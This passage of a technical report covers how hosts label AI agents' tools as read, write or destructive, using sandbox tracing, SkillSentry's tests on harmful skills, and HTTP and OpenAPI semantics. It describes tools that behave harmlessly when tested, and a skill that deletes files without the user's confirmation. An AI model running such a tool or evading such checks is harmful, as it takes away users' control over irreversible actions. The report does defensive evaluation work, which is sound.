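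A *recording proxy* sits between the tool and the internet and logs each web request. The sandbox in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) uses one to record the API calls, authorisation steps and parameters of MCP servers for services such as Notion and email.

| Recorder | Captures | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| System-call tracer | File reads and writes, new processes and network connections, in order, including failed attempts | The content of encrypted traffic |
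| Overlay file system | Files and folders that the call created, changed or deleted | Reads, network traffic, and temporary files that the tool deleted again |
| Recording proxy | The address, HTTP method and content of each web request | Local changes and other kinds of traffic |

The proxy can read encrypted requests only if the tool accepts its certificate, and some programs don't. Database changes need a separate recorder. An overlay shows that a local database file changed, but someone has to compare the tables to find out which rows the tool added or deleted.

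### Generating arguments

An input schema gives the type of each argument but rarely a realistic value. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes SandScope, a system for auditing MCP servers that fills in these values automatically. It uses a unique marker string for text, the path of a prepared file for anything that looks like a path, a small number for numbers, and "true" for true-or-false fields. Where the schema restricts the choice, it uses the first value listed. The marker strings make it easy to recognise an argument later in a result or a request.

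Always taking the first value is risky for labelling. If a tool has an `action` argument that accepts "view", "edit" or "delete", SandScope tests only "view". It also skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest deleting, writing, creating or running something. Skipping them keeps the test safe, but those are the tools a host would want labelled.

Tan and colleagues compared what 33 servers' tools appeared able to do with the network traffic they recorded:

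| | Traffic recorded | No traffic recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions or code suggest network use | 5 | 14 |
| Nothing suggests network use | 4 | 10 |

The 14 servers in the top right probably include many that would have used the network with other arguments or valid credentials. The four in the bottom left are more useful to a host. In one of them, a desktop configuration tool tried to contact an outside machine, though nothing in its metadata suggested it would.

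### Caruca

Command-line programs raise the same difficulty as agent tools, since they come in any language and often without source code. Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues (2025), in *Caruca*, derive specifications for them from their documentation and from traced runs:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the program's manual page and lists its flags and arguments with their types. It takes no part in the later steps.
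2. A generator combines these into commands with up to four flags and pairs each command with different states of the disk. A path may lead to a file, an empty folder, a folder with something in it, or nothing.
3. Caruca runs each combination on an overlay file system, with `strace` attached.
4. Fixed rules turn the records into statements of what must be true before a command and what is true after it.

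The generator produces 8,749,056 combinations for `rm`, the command that deletes files. In the resulting specification, `rm` without flags deletes a file but fails on a folder, and with the flags `-r` and `-f` it deletes either.

Lamprou and colleagues compared Caruca's output with specifications that developers had written by hand for four systems, two that speed up scripts and two that find bugs in them. The handwritten specifications cover 60 commands, and Caruca was right about 59. It failed on `git` because `git` needs an existing repository, which the generator never creates. A few of the handwritten specifications were wrong outside the cases their developers had tested.

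"Right" here means right for those four systems. One of them classifies commands by whether they can run in parallel, and its rules count `cp` as pure even though `cp` can overwrite a file. A host would have to use Caruca's statements about files instead of that classification.

The researchers also estimated how much real-world use their runs covered. They collected 666,468 commands from scripts on GitHub and matched 97.78% of them to a command that Caruca had tried. Only 10% were exact matches. Most of the other matches rely on treating any piece of text as equivalent to any other, which Lamprou and colleagues acknowledge is invalid for commands such as `xargs` that run the text they receive. When they allowed this only for commands that print or search text, 236,048 commands (35%) matched. That figure doesn't yet allow for differences in the number of arguments, but it is probably a better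 guide to how well such tests would cover agent tools, where the text itself often matters.

The language model described 116 of 120 commands perfectly. Lamprou and colleagues consider its errors minor, but one matters for labelling. The model left out three flags of the `sort` command, including one that names a compression program for `sort` to run. Caruca only tries flags it knows about, so its runs couldn't reveal that `sort` can start another program.

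Testing every combination also takes time. With up to four flags, Caruca finished 80 of the 120 commands within an hour, while 24 would need more than a day. Most MCP tools have fewer options than a Unix command, but many wait for a remote service on every call.

### From a record to a class

*CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) used recorded runs to label the 128 functions in a popular test of function calling. These functions act on simulated services, including a file system, a social network and a ticket system, so the researchers could copy the whole state before and after each call. They called each function from up to 40 different states until they had 20 successful calls, and added records from earlier tests. They labelled a function a write if any successful call changed the state, and a read otherwise. This gave 49 writes and 79 reads.

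They then repeated each write to see whether the second call changed anything. Some of the results are easy to get wrong by hand. Deleting a file is idempotent because the second attempt fails without changing anything, but moving up one folder is not, because the second call moves up another.

Comparing states couldn't determine which writes were destructive, but it gave three clues: an entry had disappeared, a balance had changed, or something new had appeared in another person's inbox or timeline. Kovalenko, Redchych and two language models then labelled every function independently. All four agreed on 38 of the 49 writes. Both models classed filing a support ticket as destructive because it reaches the support staff, but both researchers disagreed. The researchers counted a function as destructive if any of the four annotators did, which gave 24. An earlier majority vote among three of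 the annotators had given 17, so the choice of voting rule changed the label of seven functions, and approval depends on that label.

### Separating a skill's effects from the agent's

A *skill* is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to carry out a type of task. Because the skill works through the agent, a record of the run mixes the skill's effects with things the agent would have done anyway. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a controlled experiment.

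SkillSentry reads the package, notes what the advertised task requires, and lists behaviours in the code that seem to go beyond this. For each behaviour, it prepares an ordinary environment and a decoy environment, which is the same except for one added item that might trigger the behaviour, such as a fake password file. The agent then performs the same task in both environments, with and without the skill. SkillSentry discards every effect that also occurs without the skill, and a language model checks whether the remaining effects really happened and whether the task needed them.

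One skill in the tests was described as deleting temporary files only after the user confirmed, and a scanner that read only the package treated that description as accurate. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and ran the task with and without the skill, never giving confirmation. The files were deleted only in the run that used the skill.

SkillSentry detected 99.5% of the skills in a collection of harmful ones. Two other collections also contained harmless skills:

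| | SkillTrustBench | MalSkillBench |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful skills detected | 96.12% | 94.74% |
| Harmless skills wrongly flagged | 4.15% | 2.33% |
| Harmful skills detected without reading the code first | 8% | 4% |

The last row matters most for labelling tools. Runs on unguided tasks almost never met the conditions that set off the harmful behaviour. Most percentages in this part of the evaluation are multiples of four, which suggests that it used only about 25 harmful skills from each collection. Even so, the drop is far too large to be chance. Leaving out the runs without the skill raised the average false alarm rate from 3.24% to 10%.

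The method is resource-intensive, taking about two minutes and 190,000 input tokens per skill on a sample from SkillTrustBench. Passing also doesn't establish a skill's consequence class, because a skill that deletes files would pass if it openly advertised doing so.

A host can test a tool by calling it directly, without a model, so the record includes the server's own effects but none from an agent. To remove the server's effects, the host could record a separate run in which the server is started and left idle for the same length of time, then subtract whatever appears in both records. The same control could have shown how much of the score of 60.7 came from start-up alone.

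### What a clean record proves

Each run tests only one of the combinations of arguments and states that a tool's class has to cover, so *n* runs give only a lower limit:

$$\max_{i=1,\dots,n} \text{effect}(t, a_i, s_i) \;\le\; \text{class}(t)$$

A run proves that an effect can occur, but never that it can't. The upper limit still has to come from a sound analysis.

Suppose a constructed tool archives old orders, but deletes an order outright if the customer has closed their account. If this applies to a fraction *f* of inputs, then *n* independent random runs all miss it with probability

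$$(1-f)^n$$

For *f* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so a hundred runs have a 37% chance of missing a deletion that affects one order in a hundred.

| Runs | *f* = 10% | *f* = 1% | *f* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | under 0.01% | 5% | 74% |
| 3,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 5% |

If a tool has an effect on a fraction *f* of inputs, it takes about 3/*f* random runs to bring the chance of missing it down to 5%. Kovalenko and Redchych aimed for 20 clean calls per function. Even if those calls were random, they would still have a 5% chance of missing an effect that occurs on about 14% of inputs. One of their functions returned an error every time by design, and they classed it as a read because it had changed nothing in 82 failed calls. That is reasonable for a function that can only fail, but a function that failed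 only because it lacked a password might change something once it had one.

The formula also assumes that test inputs resemble real ones. If the tool deletes only orders whose customers have closed their accounts, and the test database contains no such customer, *f* is zero in the test and more runs won't help. Reading the code helped SkillSentry so much because conditions like this are easy to see there. A tester who has seen that the deletion depends on an account's status can create a closed account and find the deletion in one run.

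All this assumes that the tool behaves the same way in a test as in use. A malicious tool may detect the test and behave harmlessly, as Android malware can, and harmless code may also behave differently, for instance by switching to a demonstration mode when it has no credentials. A recorded effect is still good evidence of what the tool can do, but a clean record is weak evidence if the tool's author wants to hide what it does. The host can partly compensate by keeping the sandbox's restrictions in place after the test. For example, if a tool made no network connections during the test and the host then blocks them permanently, the tool can't make them later, even if the test was unrepresentative.

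### Servers that do not start

Researchers can't test many servers. In Afsar's random sample, 37.5% failed to start and 13.3% needed credentials. Servers that didn't work were thus almost three times as common as those with missing credentials, the usual explanation for why researchers can't test a server. A patient tester would get more of them running. MCPZoo, which uses a group of AI agents to repair servers, made 37,288 of 64,611 runnable, or 58%.

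Even popular repositories often fail a basic test. Tan and colleagues tried 91 repositories with many stars on GitHub, and only 35 completed the test. Of the rest, 19 failed to build, 31 failed to start or to complete the opening exchange, and six failed or timed out during a call. Two thirds of the repositories that were clearly dedicated MCP servers succeeded.

Credentials are a harder obstacle than broken packages. A tester can often register a trial account, but must do so by hand for each service. Also, 49.7% of the servers in the registry in August 2026 existed only as remote services, so a host had no program to put in a sandbox.

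### Running resolve_ticket against a stub

The helpdesk tool `resolve_ticket` starts easily, but testing it on the real helpdesk would change real tickets. The tester can instead set `HELPDESK` to the address of a *stub*, a small program that accepts the same requests and returns a fixed reply. The OpenAPI entry lists only one response, status 200, so the stub returns that. A call with the ticket number `T-test-1` and the note `N-test-2` leaves these records:

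| Recorder | Record, after subtracting an idle run |
|---|---|
| System-call tracer | Opens `agent.log` for appending, writes one line, connects to the stub |
| Overlay file system | `agent.log` has a new line, "resolved T-test-1" |
| Stub | A POST request to `/tickets/T-test-1/resolve`, with `N-test-2` as the note |

The records confirm the static analysis and prove that both effects occur, which the analysis alone did not. A second call with the same arguments adds another line to the log, so the tool isn't idempotent. If the tester had left `HELPDESK` unchanged and put a recording proxy in front of the network, the log would also show the real destination. A ticket number such as `4711/delete?` would also expose the unchecked address, though a marker string like SandScope's might not.

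In a sandbox with no network and no stub, the request would fail and the tool would return an error. The log would still list the ticket as resolved, because the code writes that entry before sending the request. A rule that counted only successful calls would miss this write and could label the tool as read-only.

With the stub, the worst effect recorded is a write. That label matches the author's annotations but is wrong, because the real helpdesk also sends an email. The stub sends none, so *f* is zero for the effect that determines the tool's class, and no number of runs would change the label. The tester could program the stub to send an email, but only after learning from another source that the helpdesk does.

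## Effects that happen inside remote services

Calling `resolve_ticket` causes the helpdesk to send an email. Code analysis and local runs both miss this, and better versions of them would too, because everything on the machine where the tool runs is the same whether or not the helpdesk sends the email.

### Two services that a client can't tell apart

This constructed tool passes a message to a mail service:

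```python
def add_message(to, text):
    reply = requests.post(f"{MAIL}/messages", json={"to": to, "text": text})
    return reply.json()["id"]
```

Suppose two services accept this request and return the same ID, but service A saves the message as a draft while service B sends it immediately. On EffectWorld's scale, the tool is a write with service A, because the user can still edit or discard the draft, and destructive with service B.

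The tool's first request depends only on its code, its arguments and the state of its own machine, so it is the same for both services. Both services give the same reply, so whatever the tool does next is also the same, including any second request, and so on until the tool returns. If *T*(*c*, *S*) stands for everything a recorder on the tool's machine can log when code *c* uses service *S*, then

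$$T(c, A) = T(c, B)$$

A method that computes a label *L* from only the code and these records must therefore give both cases the same label:

$$L(c, T(c, A)) = L(c, T(c, B))$$

The true classes differ, so at least one of the two labels is wrong. Guessing doesn't help, because the error rates for the two services always add up to 100%. A method that answers "write" with probability *p* and "destructive" otherwise is wrong about service A with probability 1 − *p* and about service B with probability *p*.

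Real services rarely give identical replies, and service B might well include `"status": "sent"` in its reply. That would be useful evidence, but it is a statement by the service's developers, and the tool would work just as well without it. The two services would also have different addresses, and someone who recognised an address could look up what the service does, but that knowledge too comes from outside the code and the trace.

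A method can avoid the error by not choosing a single class, as the static analysis of `resolve_ticket` did. A host that then acts on the more severe class is right about service B but treats service A as more severe than it is. *Cordon* (2026), a design for adding transactions to agents' tool use, is similarly cautious. It treats local changes as reversible, and outgoing messages and API calls as effects that may be irreversible once released. The system therefore has to decide whether to allow a request before sending it, regardless of what the service would do with it.

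### The same request in two helpdesk accounts

For a tool like `resolve_ticket`, the two services can be two accounts with the same company. Zendesk, which sells helpdesk software, sends notification emails through *triggers*, which are rules that each account's administrator can change. One of the standard triggers emails the customer when a support worker adds a public comment to a ticket. Zendesk's *How can I stop sending an email to customers* explains that an administrator can prevent this for solved tickets by adding a condition that stops the trigger from running when the ticket's status changes to solved. If an administrator deactivates every trigger, Zendesk sends no notification emails about tickets.

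If the helpdesk behind `resolve_ticket` worked this way and stored the note as a public comment, the same request to the same address would email the customer under one account but not under another, and the OpenAPI entry would be identical for both. The correct label would therefore depend on the account as well as the tool.

Stored data can make a similar difference within one account. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which proposes a scale for the severity of agents' actions, lists ten office tools that do more than read data. The arguments of a `create_calendar_event` call show whether the event involves anyone outside the organisation, but for `reschedule_calendar_event` and `cancel_calendar_event`, someone has to look up the event and check its participants. Anyone labelling these tools in advance has to assume that some events include outsiders.

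### How many tools depend on remote services

Afsar counted the servers in the official MCP registry twice, 39 days apart:

| Where the server runs | 14 July 2026 | 22 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Installed locally only | 8,340 (50.4%) | 10,530 (43.6%) |
| Remote only | 7,057 (42.6%) | 12,004 (49.7%) |
| Both | 852 (5.1%) | 1,224 (5.1%) |
| Not declared | 299 (1.8%) | 377 (1.6%) |

Remote-only servers overtook locally installed ones in this period. Afsar warns that two counts are too few to establish a trend and that the registry relies on what authors declare. A few large publishers, like the dominant one in Trofimov and Novikov's sample, may also account for much of the rise.

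For a remote-only server, the host usually doesn't even have the code that receives the tool call. Some developers publish that code, but the host can't easily check that the running server matches it. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) points out that servers in production may differ from their registry entries because of version differences, added wrappers and the operator's configuration.

A locally installed server often contains only the code that forwards requests to a remote service. Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2025) measured this for official servers in *From REST to MCP*. Starting from a catalogue that Anthropic maintained, they selected the 116 repositories that had at least ten GitHub stars and belonged to vendors with a public REST API. They then traced each tool from its handler to the first outside service it contacted. Of the 114 servers whose tools they could list,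 87 (76.3%) called the vendor's API in every tool, and another 14 (12.3%) did so in some tools.

Of those 87 servers, 80 did little more than turn the arguments into a request and return the reply. Half of the 87 could run only as a local process. A host could have all the code for these servers and still learn almost nothing from it about the effects of a call.

The sample overstates how common this is, because it includes only vendors that have an API to wrap. Those vendors' repositories made up 165 of the 279 usable ones in the catalogue. If the less popular repositories resemble the popular ones, and none of the other 114 wraps a web API, then about half of the catalogue still depends at least partly on a web API. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) covers a wider collection and reports that, of 4,095 servers whose code used at least one security-sensitive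 function, more than 2,700 made network requests. This is a less precise measure, because some of those requests may only fetch web pages.

### Evidence from outside the client

To tell service A from service B, a host needs information that comes from the service or from the people who run it. There are several ways to get some:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
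| The service's API specification | Which operation the request invokes | Emails, charges and webhooks that the specification doesn't mention |
| The scope of the access token | Which operations the service will refuse | Anything the service does after accepting a request |
| A test account | Effects that occur on that account | Effects that depend on the live account's settings, or that a sandbox suppresses |
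| State read back after a call | Changes to records that the API exposes | Unlogged emails and webhooks, and jobs that run later |
| A statement by the operator | Effects that the operator knows about and discloses | Rules that customers add, and actions by other companies' systems |

#### Looking up the request

A host can often get the HTTP method and path from the tool's code or a recorded request, then look them up in the service's OpenAPI specification. For `resolve_ticket`, the matching operation is `resolveTicket`.

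Many tools don't contain the API path, because they call the service through a library or a command-line program. Mastouri and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-4.1, match tools to operations, mainly by their names, descriptions and parameters. They tested it on 298 tools they had matched by hand. On average, 90% of the operations it chose for a tool were correct, and it found 84% of the correct ones. It chose exactly the right set for 78% of the tools. For labelling, missing an operation is more dangerous than choosing a wrong one, because a tool that reads a record and then deletes it would look harmless if the model found only the read.

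The effect of a request can depend on its contents as much as on its address. The payment company Stripe creates every invoice as a draft. According to Stripe's *Automatic invoice advancement*, a program that creates an invoice through the API can set the `auto_advance` field to true to let Stripe manage the next steps. Stripe then finalises the invoice about an hour later and, depending on how the customer pays, either attempts to take the payment or may email the invoice to the customer. Setting the field to false turns off most of this. The value therefore determines whether the request only saves a draft or can also lead to a charge, and an analysis of the tool's code can find it if the author wrote it into the program. Whether some of the emails go out still depends on the account's settings.

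The specification can't be used to identify effects it leaves out, such as the email that `resolveTicket` triggers. A separate problem is how far an operation's class can be determined from its method and other fields.

#### Token scopes as an upper bound

A service usually requires an access token. With OAuth, a common standard for granting access, the token can have *scopes* that limit what its holder may do. If the service enforces these scopes, a tool can't use the token for operations they exclude, even if its code tries to. For example, Google describes the Gmail scope `gmail.readonly` as permission to view messages and settings, so a tool whose only Gmail token has this scope can't send or delete mail through Gmail.

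If *O* is the set of operations that the token permits, then for a tool that acts only through this service,

$$\text{class}(t) \le \max_{o \in O} \text{class}(o)$$

The condition matters, because a tool can read mail with `gmail.readonly` and post it to another server, which needs no permission from Gmail.

This bound is only as precise as the scopes the service defines. Google's scope `gmail.compose` covers both managing drafts and sending emails, and Google lists no scope that permits drafts alone. A token for a tool that only saves drafts therefore also permits sending, so its scope can't distinguish service A from service B. The scope `gmail.modify` does usefully exclude immediate, permanent deletion that bypasses the trash.

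A scope also limits which requests the service accepts, but not what the service does after accepting one. If the helpdesk issued a token that could only update tickets, `resolve_ticket` would still work and the customer would still get the email, because the helpdesk sends it with its own permissions. Anyone who concluded from the scope that the tool can't cause an email to be sent would under-label it.

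Many tools have no OAuth scopes to inspect. Of the 87 servers Mastouri and colleagues studied more closely, 42 used an API key and only nine used OAuth. Some services let customers restrict a key, but the host would have to learn how each service does this. Of the 414 internet-facing servers Padilla tested, 91.8% had no OAuth login. A host can connect to such a server without a token, but it can't see which credentials the server uses with the services behind it.

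#### Test accounts and vendor sandboxes

A tester can use a test account to find out whether the tool sends the email, without interpreting any code. They register with the helpdesk, create a ticket with their own address as the customer's, call `resolve_ticket` and check their inbox. If the email arrives, that is enough to classify the tool as destructive.

Even if a test account sends no email, the live account may send one, because its administrator may have added triggers that the test account lacks. Effects can also depend on the subscription. Zendesk adds its rule for sending satisfaction surveys only on certain plans, and only if the customer has turned on ratings, so a test on a cheaper plan would never show the survey. A vendor's sandbox hides the effects the tester is looking for if it holds back emails and charges to make testing safe.

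#### Reading state back

After a call, a host can ask the service for the affected records and compare them with a copy from before the call. Kovalenko and Redchych had ideal conditions for this because they tested simulated services, where they could copy private data as well as public data. They also excluded four items that would have distorted the comparison, such as random-number generators and a clock reading. One function, `cd`, changed only private data, so comparing only the public records would have led to it being classed as a read.

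On a real service, the host gets only the records the API returns. For `resolve_ticket`, these would show the new status and perhaps the note. They might not show the email, because sending it may not change any field of the ticket.

An audit log can show effects that happen inside a remote service. According to Zendesk's *Ticket Audit events reference*, a ticket's log can include each notification that a rule sent, with its subject, text, recipients and the rule responsible. Separate entries record text messages and information pushed to outside systems. A host that read such a log after one test call would find the email to the customer without needing access to the customer's inbox.

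Even this log records only what the service itself does. A *webhook* is a request that a service sends to another program when something happens. Zendesk's *Webhook event types* explains that an administrator can connect a webhook to a trigger. Resolving a ticket could therefore also start a program at a third company. A log entry could show that data left Zendesk, but not whether the receiving program issued a refund.

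A check made immediately after a call can also miss effects that happen later. If a host checked a Stripe invoice just after creating it, it would find a draft, even if Stripe was due to charge the customer an hour later. Zendesk closes solved tickets after four days by default. Administrators can set the delay to anything from an hour to 28 days, but they can't turn the rule off. A customer can reopen a solved ticket by replying to it, but a reply to a closed ticket creates a new ticket. A host that checked just after a ticket was solved would therefore correctly find that it could be reopened, but a few days later it couldn't be, even if there had been no further calls.

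Reading state back also detects an effect only after it has happened. It can correct the label for the next call, but if the first call emailed a customer, that email has already been sent. The first call should therefore use a test account.

#### Statements by the operator

The company that runs a service can read the code that outsiders can't see. Some of these companies, such as GitHub and Notion, also write the MCP tools for their services, so they can use that knowledge when they annotate the tools. For example, the helpdesk company could declare `resolve_ticket` destructive without having to infer it.

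An operator's general documentation can describe only the standard behaviour. Zendesk's help pages say that a public comment normally sends an email, but they can't cover a trigger that one customer added last week. An operator that runs its own MCP server could check the account's triggers before it sends the host a list of tools, and label each tool for that account. It still couldn't guarantee what the programs that receive its webhooks would do. For a company that uses `resolve_ticket`, the quickest way to find out what the tool does may be to ask its helpdesk administrator, who can look up which rules run when someone resolves a ticket.

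## Labelling OpenAPI operations

Once a host has matched a tool to an operation in the service's OpenAPI document, it can use everything the document lists for that operation. Besides the method and path, this can include a name for programs (the `operationId`), a summary, a longer description, the parameters and request body, the possible responses and the access a caller needs. OpenAPI has no standard field for whether an operation changes anything or whether the change is reversible, so the host has to infer the operation's class from fields that developers filled in for other reasons. The method is the best place to start because it has the same official meaning for every service.

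### Safe and idempotent methods

*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the current HTTP standard (RFC 9110), defines two properties of methods. A method is *safe* if the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. It is *idempotent* if repeating a request has no further intended effect. GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE are safe. PUT, DELETE and all the safe methods are idempotent. According to MDN's *Idempotent*, POST and PATCH are not guaranteed to be. For rarer methods, a host can look up both properties in IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014).

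Both definitions cover only what the client asks for. A server may log every GET request, and Fielding notes that following an advertisement's link often charges the advertiser. GET still counts as safe because the client didn't request the charge and "cannot be held accountable for it". EffectWorld's consequence classes don't depend on blame, so a tool whose call moves money is destructive on its scale even if the request was a GET.

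HTTP's designers did have approval in mind. The standard recommends that a client distinguish safe from unsafe methods when it offers actions to a user, so that the user knows about an unsafe action before it happens. But the standard has no concept of a change that someone can undo, so the default classes in this table are an interpretation:

| Method | Safe | Idempotent | Default class | When the default is wrong |
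|---|---|---|---|---|
| GET, HEAD, OPTIONS, TRACE | Yes | Yes | Read | The service changes something anyway |
| QUERY | Yes | Yes | Read | The same |
| PUT | No | Yes | Write | Nobody can restore the version it replaced |
| PATCH | No | Not guaranteed | Write | The changed field cancels an order |
| DELETE | No | Yes | Destructive | The service keeps deleted items in a recycle bin |
| POST | No | Not guaranteed | None | |

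The default label for DELETE is a guess about what the service does. According to Fielding, DELETE is a request to remove the link between an address and its content, and the server may or may not destroy the content itself.

POST gets no default label because a server handles it "according to the resource's own specific semantics", so a POST request could do anything. Services use it for searches, new records, payments and deletions. Searching with POST is valid, and Fielding suggests it for some lookups to keep sensitive data out of the URL.

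### The QUERY method

HTTP now has a better method for such searches. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a request that carries its search terms in the body, like POST, but is safe and idempotent, like GET. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it in June 2026 as RFC 10008, a Proposed Standard. QUERY is the first new standard method since PATCH in 2010, according to InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026).

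Reschke and colleagues justify the QUERY method with almost the same reason a labeller would give. When a client sends a search by POST, nobody can tell that the request is safe without specific knowledge of the server. If the client uses QUERY instead, the method alone is enough to classify the operation as a read, provided the service follows the standard. This will help only with services that adopt QUERY, and existing POST searches will stay ambiguous until somebody rewrites them.

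### Google Web Accelerator

In May 2005, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing by following the links on the current page, using GET requests, before the user clicked them. Two days later, Hicks (2005) reported in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* that users of two web applications from 37signals had complained about deleted accounts. 37signals had traced the deletions to Web Accelerator, which had been following links that deleted things in its applications.

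A confirmation prompt in the page worked only for callers that ran its script. In a post quoted by Gruber (2005), 37signals' president, Jason Fried, explained that Web Accelerator ignored the JavaScript prompt "Are you sure you want to delete this?" and performed the action anyway. An agent's host has more control, because it forwards every tool call and can hold any of them back.

Google had tried to avoid such links by making Web Accelerator skip any link with a question mark in it, because Google expected links that performed deletions to contain one. That rule would skip `/page?do=delete` but follow `/delete/4711`. Marissa Mayer, Google's director of consumer web, conceded that the assumption might be wrong. Fried conceded that deletions should technically use buttons rather than links, but said that many sites departed from the standards.

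The standard of the time also allowed exceptions. It stated that GET "SHOULD NOT" take any action other than retrieval, and Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, pointed out that this phrase permits exceptions for valid reasons in such documents. RFC 9110 is stricter about addresses that select an unsafe action, such as `/page?do=delete`. The owner of such an address must disable that action for safe methods, but a host can't check from the OpenAPI document whether the service does this.

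In *Google Web Accelerator* (Signal v. Noise, 2005), 37signals advised other developers to refuse requests that carried a "prefetch" marker. A service usually can't protect itself from an agent this way, because an agent's request looks like one from any other program.

### How often APIs break the rules

In *Validating HTTP Semantics in REST APIs With Constructed Call Sequence Scenarios*, Sahin and Arcuri (2026) looked for violations of HTTP semantics in 36 open-source web APIs. Their program, EvoMaster, generated test requests for an hour per API and then built short sequences from the successful ones. To test a DELETE operation, for example, it fetched an item, deleted it and tried to fetch it again. They repeated the experiment five times and checked the reported faults by hand.

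They found 166 faults. Of these, 133 were differences between the methods that a server listed for a path and the methods in its OpenAPI document, which says little about the class of any one operation. These three types matter more for labels:

| Fault | Average number per run | APIs affected |
|---|---|---|
| DELETE reports success, but the item is still there | 13.4 | 3 |
| PUT updates part of an item instead of replacing it | 9.9 | 9 |
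| PUT has a further effect when a client repeats it | 4.6 | 1 |

In the API with the third fault, a PUT request to `/app/api/assignments/update` adds a new assignment every time. A host that inferred `idempotentHint` from the HTTP method would retry this request after a lost connection and could create duplicates.

The averages cover 1,488 operations, so these faults are uncommon, although EvoMaster can detect them only where it first makes a successful request. None of the nine checks tests for GET requests that change something, the violation most likely to make a host run a harmful call unattended. Sahin and Arcuri mention seeing APIs that created items in response to GET requests, but don't count them.

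A figure from student projects doesn't clearly fill this gap. *REST in Pieces* (2025) reports that 33 of 40 student-built web applications broke a rule called GETRetrieve, which it describes as ensuring that GET is used only for retrieval. A program called RESTRuler detected the violations, but the paper *RESTRuler* (Bogner, Kotstein and colleagues, 2024) words the rule the other way round, saying that retrieval must use GET. *Do RESTful API Design Rules Have an Impact on the Understandability* (2023) gives `POST /events/search` as an example of a violation, because a search should use GET. Many of the 33 applications may therefore only have read data with POST. A host that treated every POST as a change would ask for approval too often with these applications, but it wouldn't run anything harmful.

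### Clues besides the method

The other fields of an operation can narrow its class, especially for POST. The examples here are constructed:

| Field | Example | What it suggests | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| `operationId` | `cancelOrder` | Destructive | Developers choose names freely |
| Path | `POST /events/search` | Read | Many paths contain only nouns |
| Summary or description | "Send a receipt to the customer" | Destructive | It may leave effects out |
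| Request body | `status` can be "cancelled" | A PATCH that can cancel orders | A plain string doesn't list its values |
| Responses | 201, "Created" | At least a write | 200 fits any class |
| Security | The scope `tickets:read` | Read | One scope may cover several classes |
| Callbacks | A request that the service will send to another address | Data leaves the service | The field isn't for emails or charges |
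| Extensions | A field whose name starts with `x-` | Whatever its inventor defined | Other programs ignore it |

Response codes can also reveal that an operation uses the wrong method before anyone calls it. Sahin and Arcuri describe SCOAS, a checker that applies 24 rules about response codes to OpenAPI documents. One rule is that a GET operation shouldn't list 201 among its responses, because that code means the request created something. A host could class such a GET operation as a write.

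How much a path reveals about an operation depends on how the API's designer names paths. Under two of RESTRuler's 14 design rules, paths shouldn't contain words such as "create" or "delete", and an operation that performs some other action should have a verb for a name. An API that follows both rules therefore indicates an ordinary deletion through the HTTP method rather than the path, and uses verbs in paths for other actions, such as `/tickets/{ticket_id}/resolve`.

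This constructed function combines the method with the words in the `operationId`, path and summary:

```python
SERIOUS = {"delete", "remove", "cancel", "send", "notify", "pay", "refund"}
LOOKUP = {"search", "find", "list", "query"}

def classify(method, words):
    if method == "DELETE" or words & SERIOUS:
        return "destructive"
    if method in {"GET", "HEAD", "OPTIONS", "TRACE", "QUERY"}:
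        return "read"
    if method in {"PUT", "PATCH"}:
        return "write"
    return "read" if words & LOOKUP else "undecided"
```

The function checks for words that suggest serious effects before it checks for a safe HTTP method, so it would class a GET operation called `deleteAccount` as destructive. But matching single words can mislabel operations. "List refund requests" is also classed as destructive, because it contains "refund". A POST operation with the summary "Save a search" is classed as a read, although it stores something. "Update an order" is classed as a write even if the request can set the order's status to "cancelled", because the function doesn't check the request body.

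Longer word lists have limited benefit. RESTRuler's check for verbs in paths needs a dictionary of more than 800 compound nouns to avoid false matches. To test the whole program, Bogner and colleagues asked seven API experts to construct 111 complicated violations of its 14 rules. RESTRuler found 68% of them, but only 46% for the hardest rule, and 91% of its reports were correct. Only two of the rules concern HTTP methods, so these results don't measure labelling, but they show how much text rules can miss when people try to write difficult cases.

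### OpenAI's consequential flag

OpenAI lets a service's developers declare the answer themselves. Its GPT actions allow customised versions of ChatGPT to call web APIs, and they read an extension field called `x-openai-isConsequential`. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* explains the three cases:

| Value | What ChatGPT does |
|---|---|
| `true` | Asks for confirmation before every call, with no "always allow" button |
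| `false` | Shows an "always allow" button |
| Missing | Treats GET operations as `false` and all others as `true` |

OpenAI's example of a consequential action is booking and paying for a hotel room. The field has only two values, so a correctable write and an irreversible payment get the same treatment unless a developer marks the write as `false`. With `false`, the user is still asked to approve the call at first but can choose not to be asked again.

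The field is still in OpenAI's documentation, and Microsoft has adopted it for Microsoft 365 Copilot. By default, Copilot normally offers an "always allow" option for GET operations but not for POST, PATCH, PUT or DELETE. Microsoft advises developers to set the field to `true` for any action with side effects in the external system.

Under either default, a search sent by POST prompts the user every time, so developers have a reason to override the default. In the OpenAI forum thread *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT*, one developer reports that setting the field to `false` works on a POST request. That is the right setting for a search, but on a payment it would also let users switch off the prompt.

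LornaJane's *Add OpenAI flags to OpenAPI descriptions* shows how to add the `x-openai-isConsequential` field to every POST operation at once with an Overlay, a file of edits to an OpenAPI document. Its example sets the field to `true`, which changes nothing in ChatGPT because that is already the default for POST operations. As with MCP's `destructiveHint`, the informative value is `false`, which makes the host less cautious.

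OpenAI also limits the summary or description of each operation to 300 characters. That is enough to mention an email to the customer, but it leaves little room to describe several side effects and when they occur.

### Rules for generating MCP annotations

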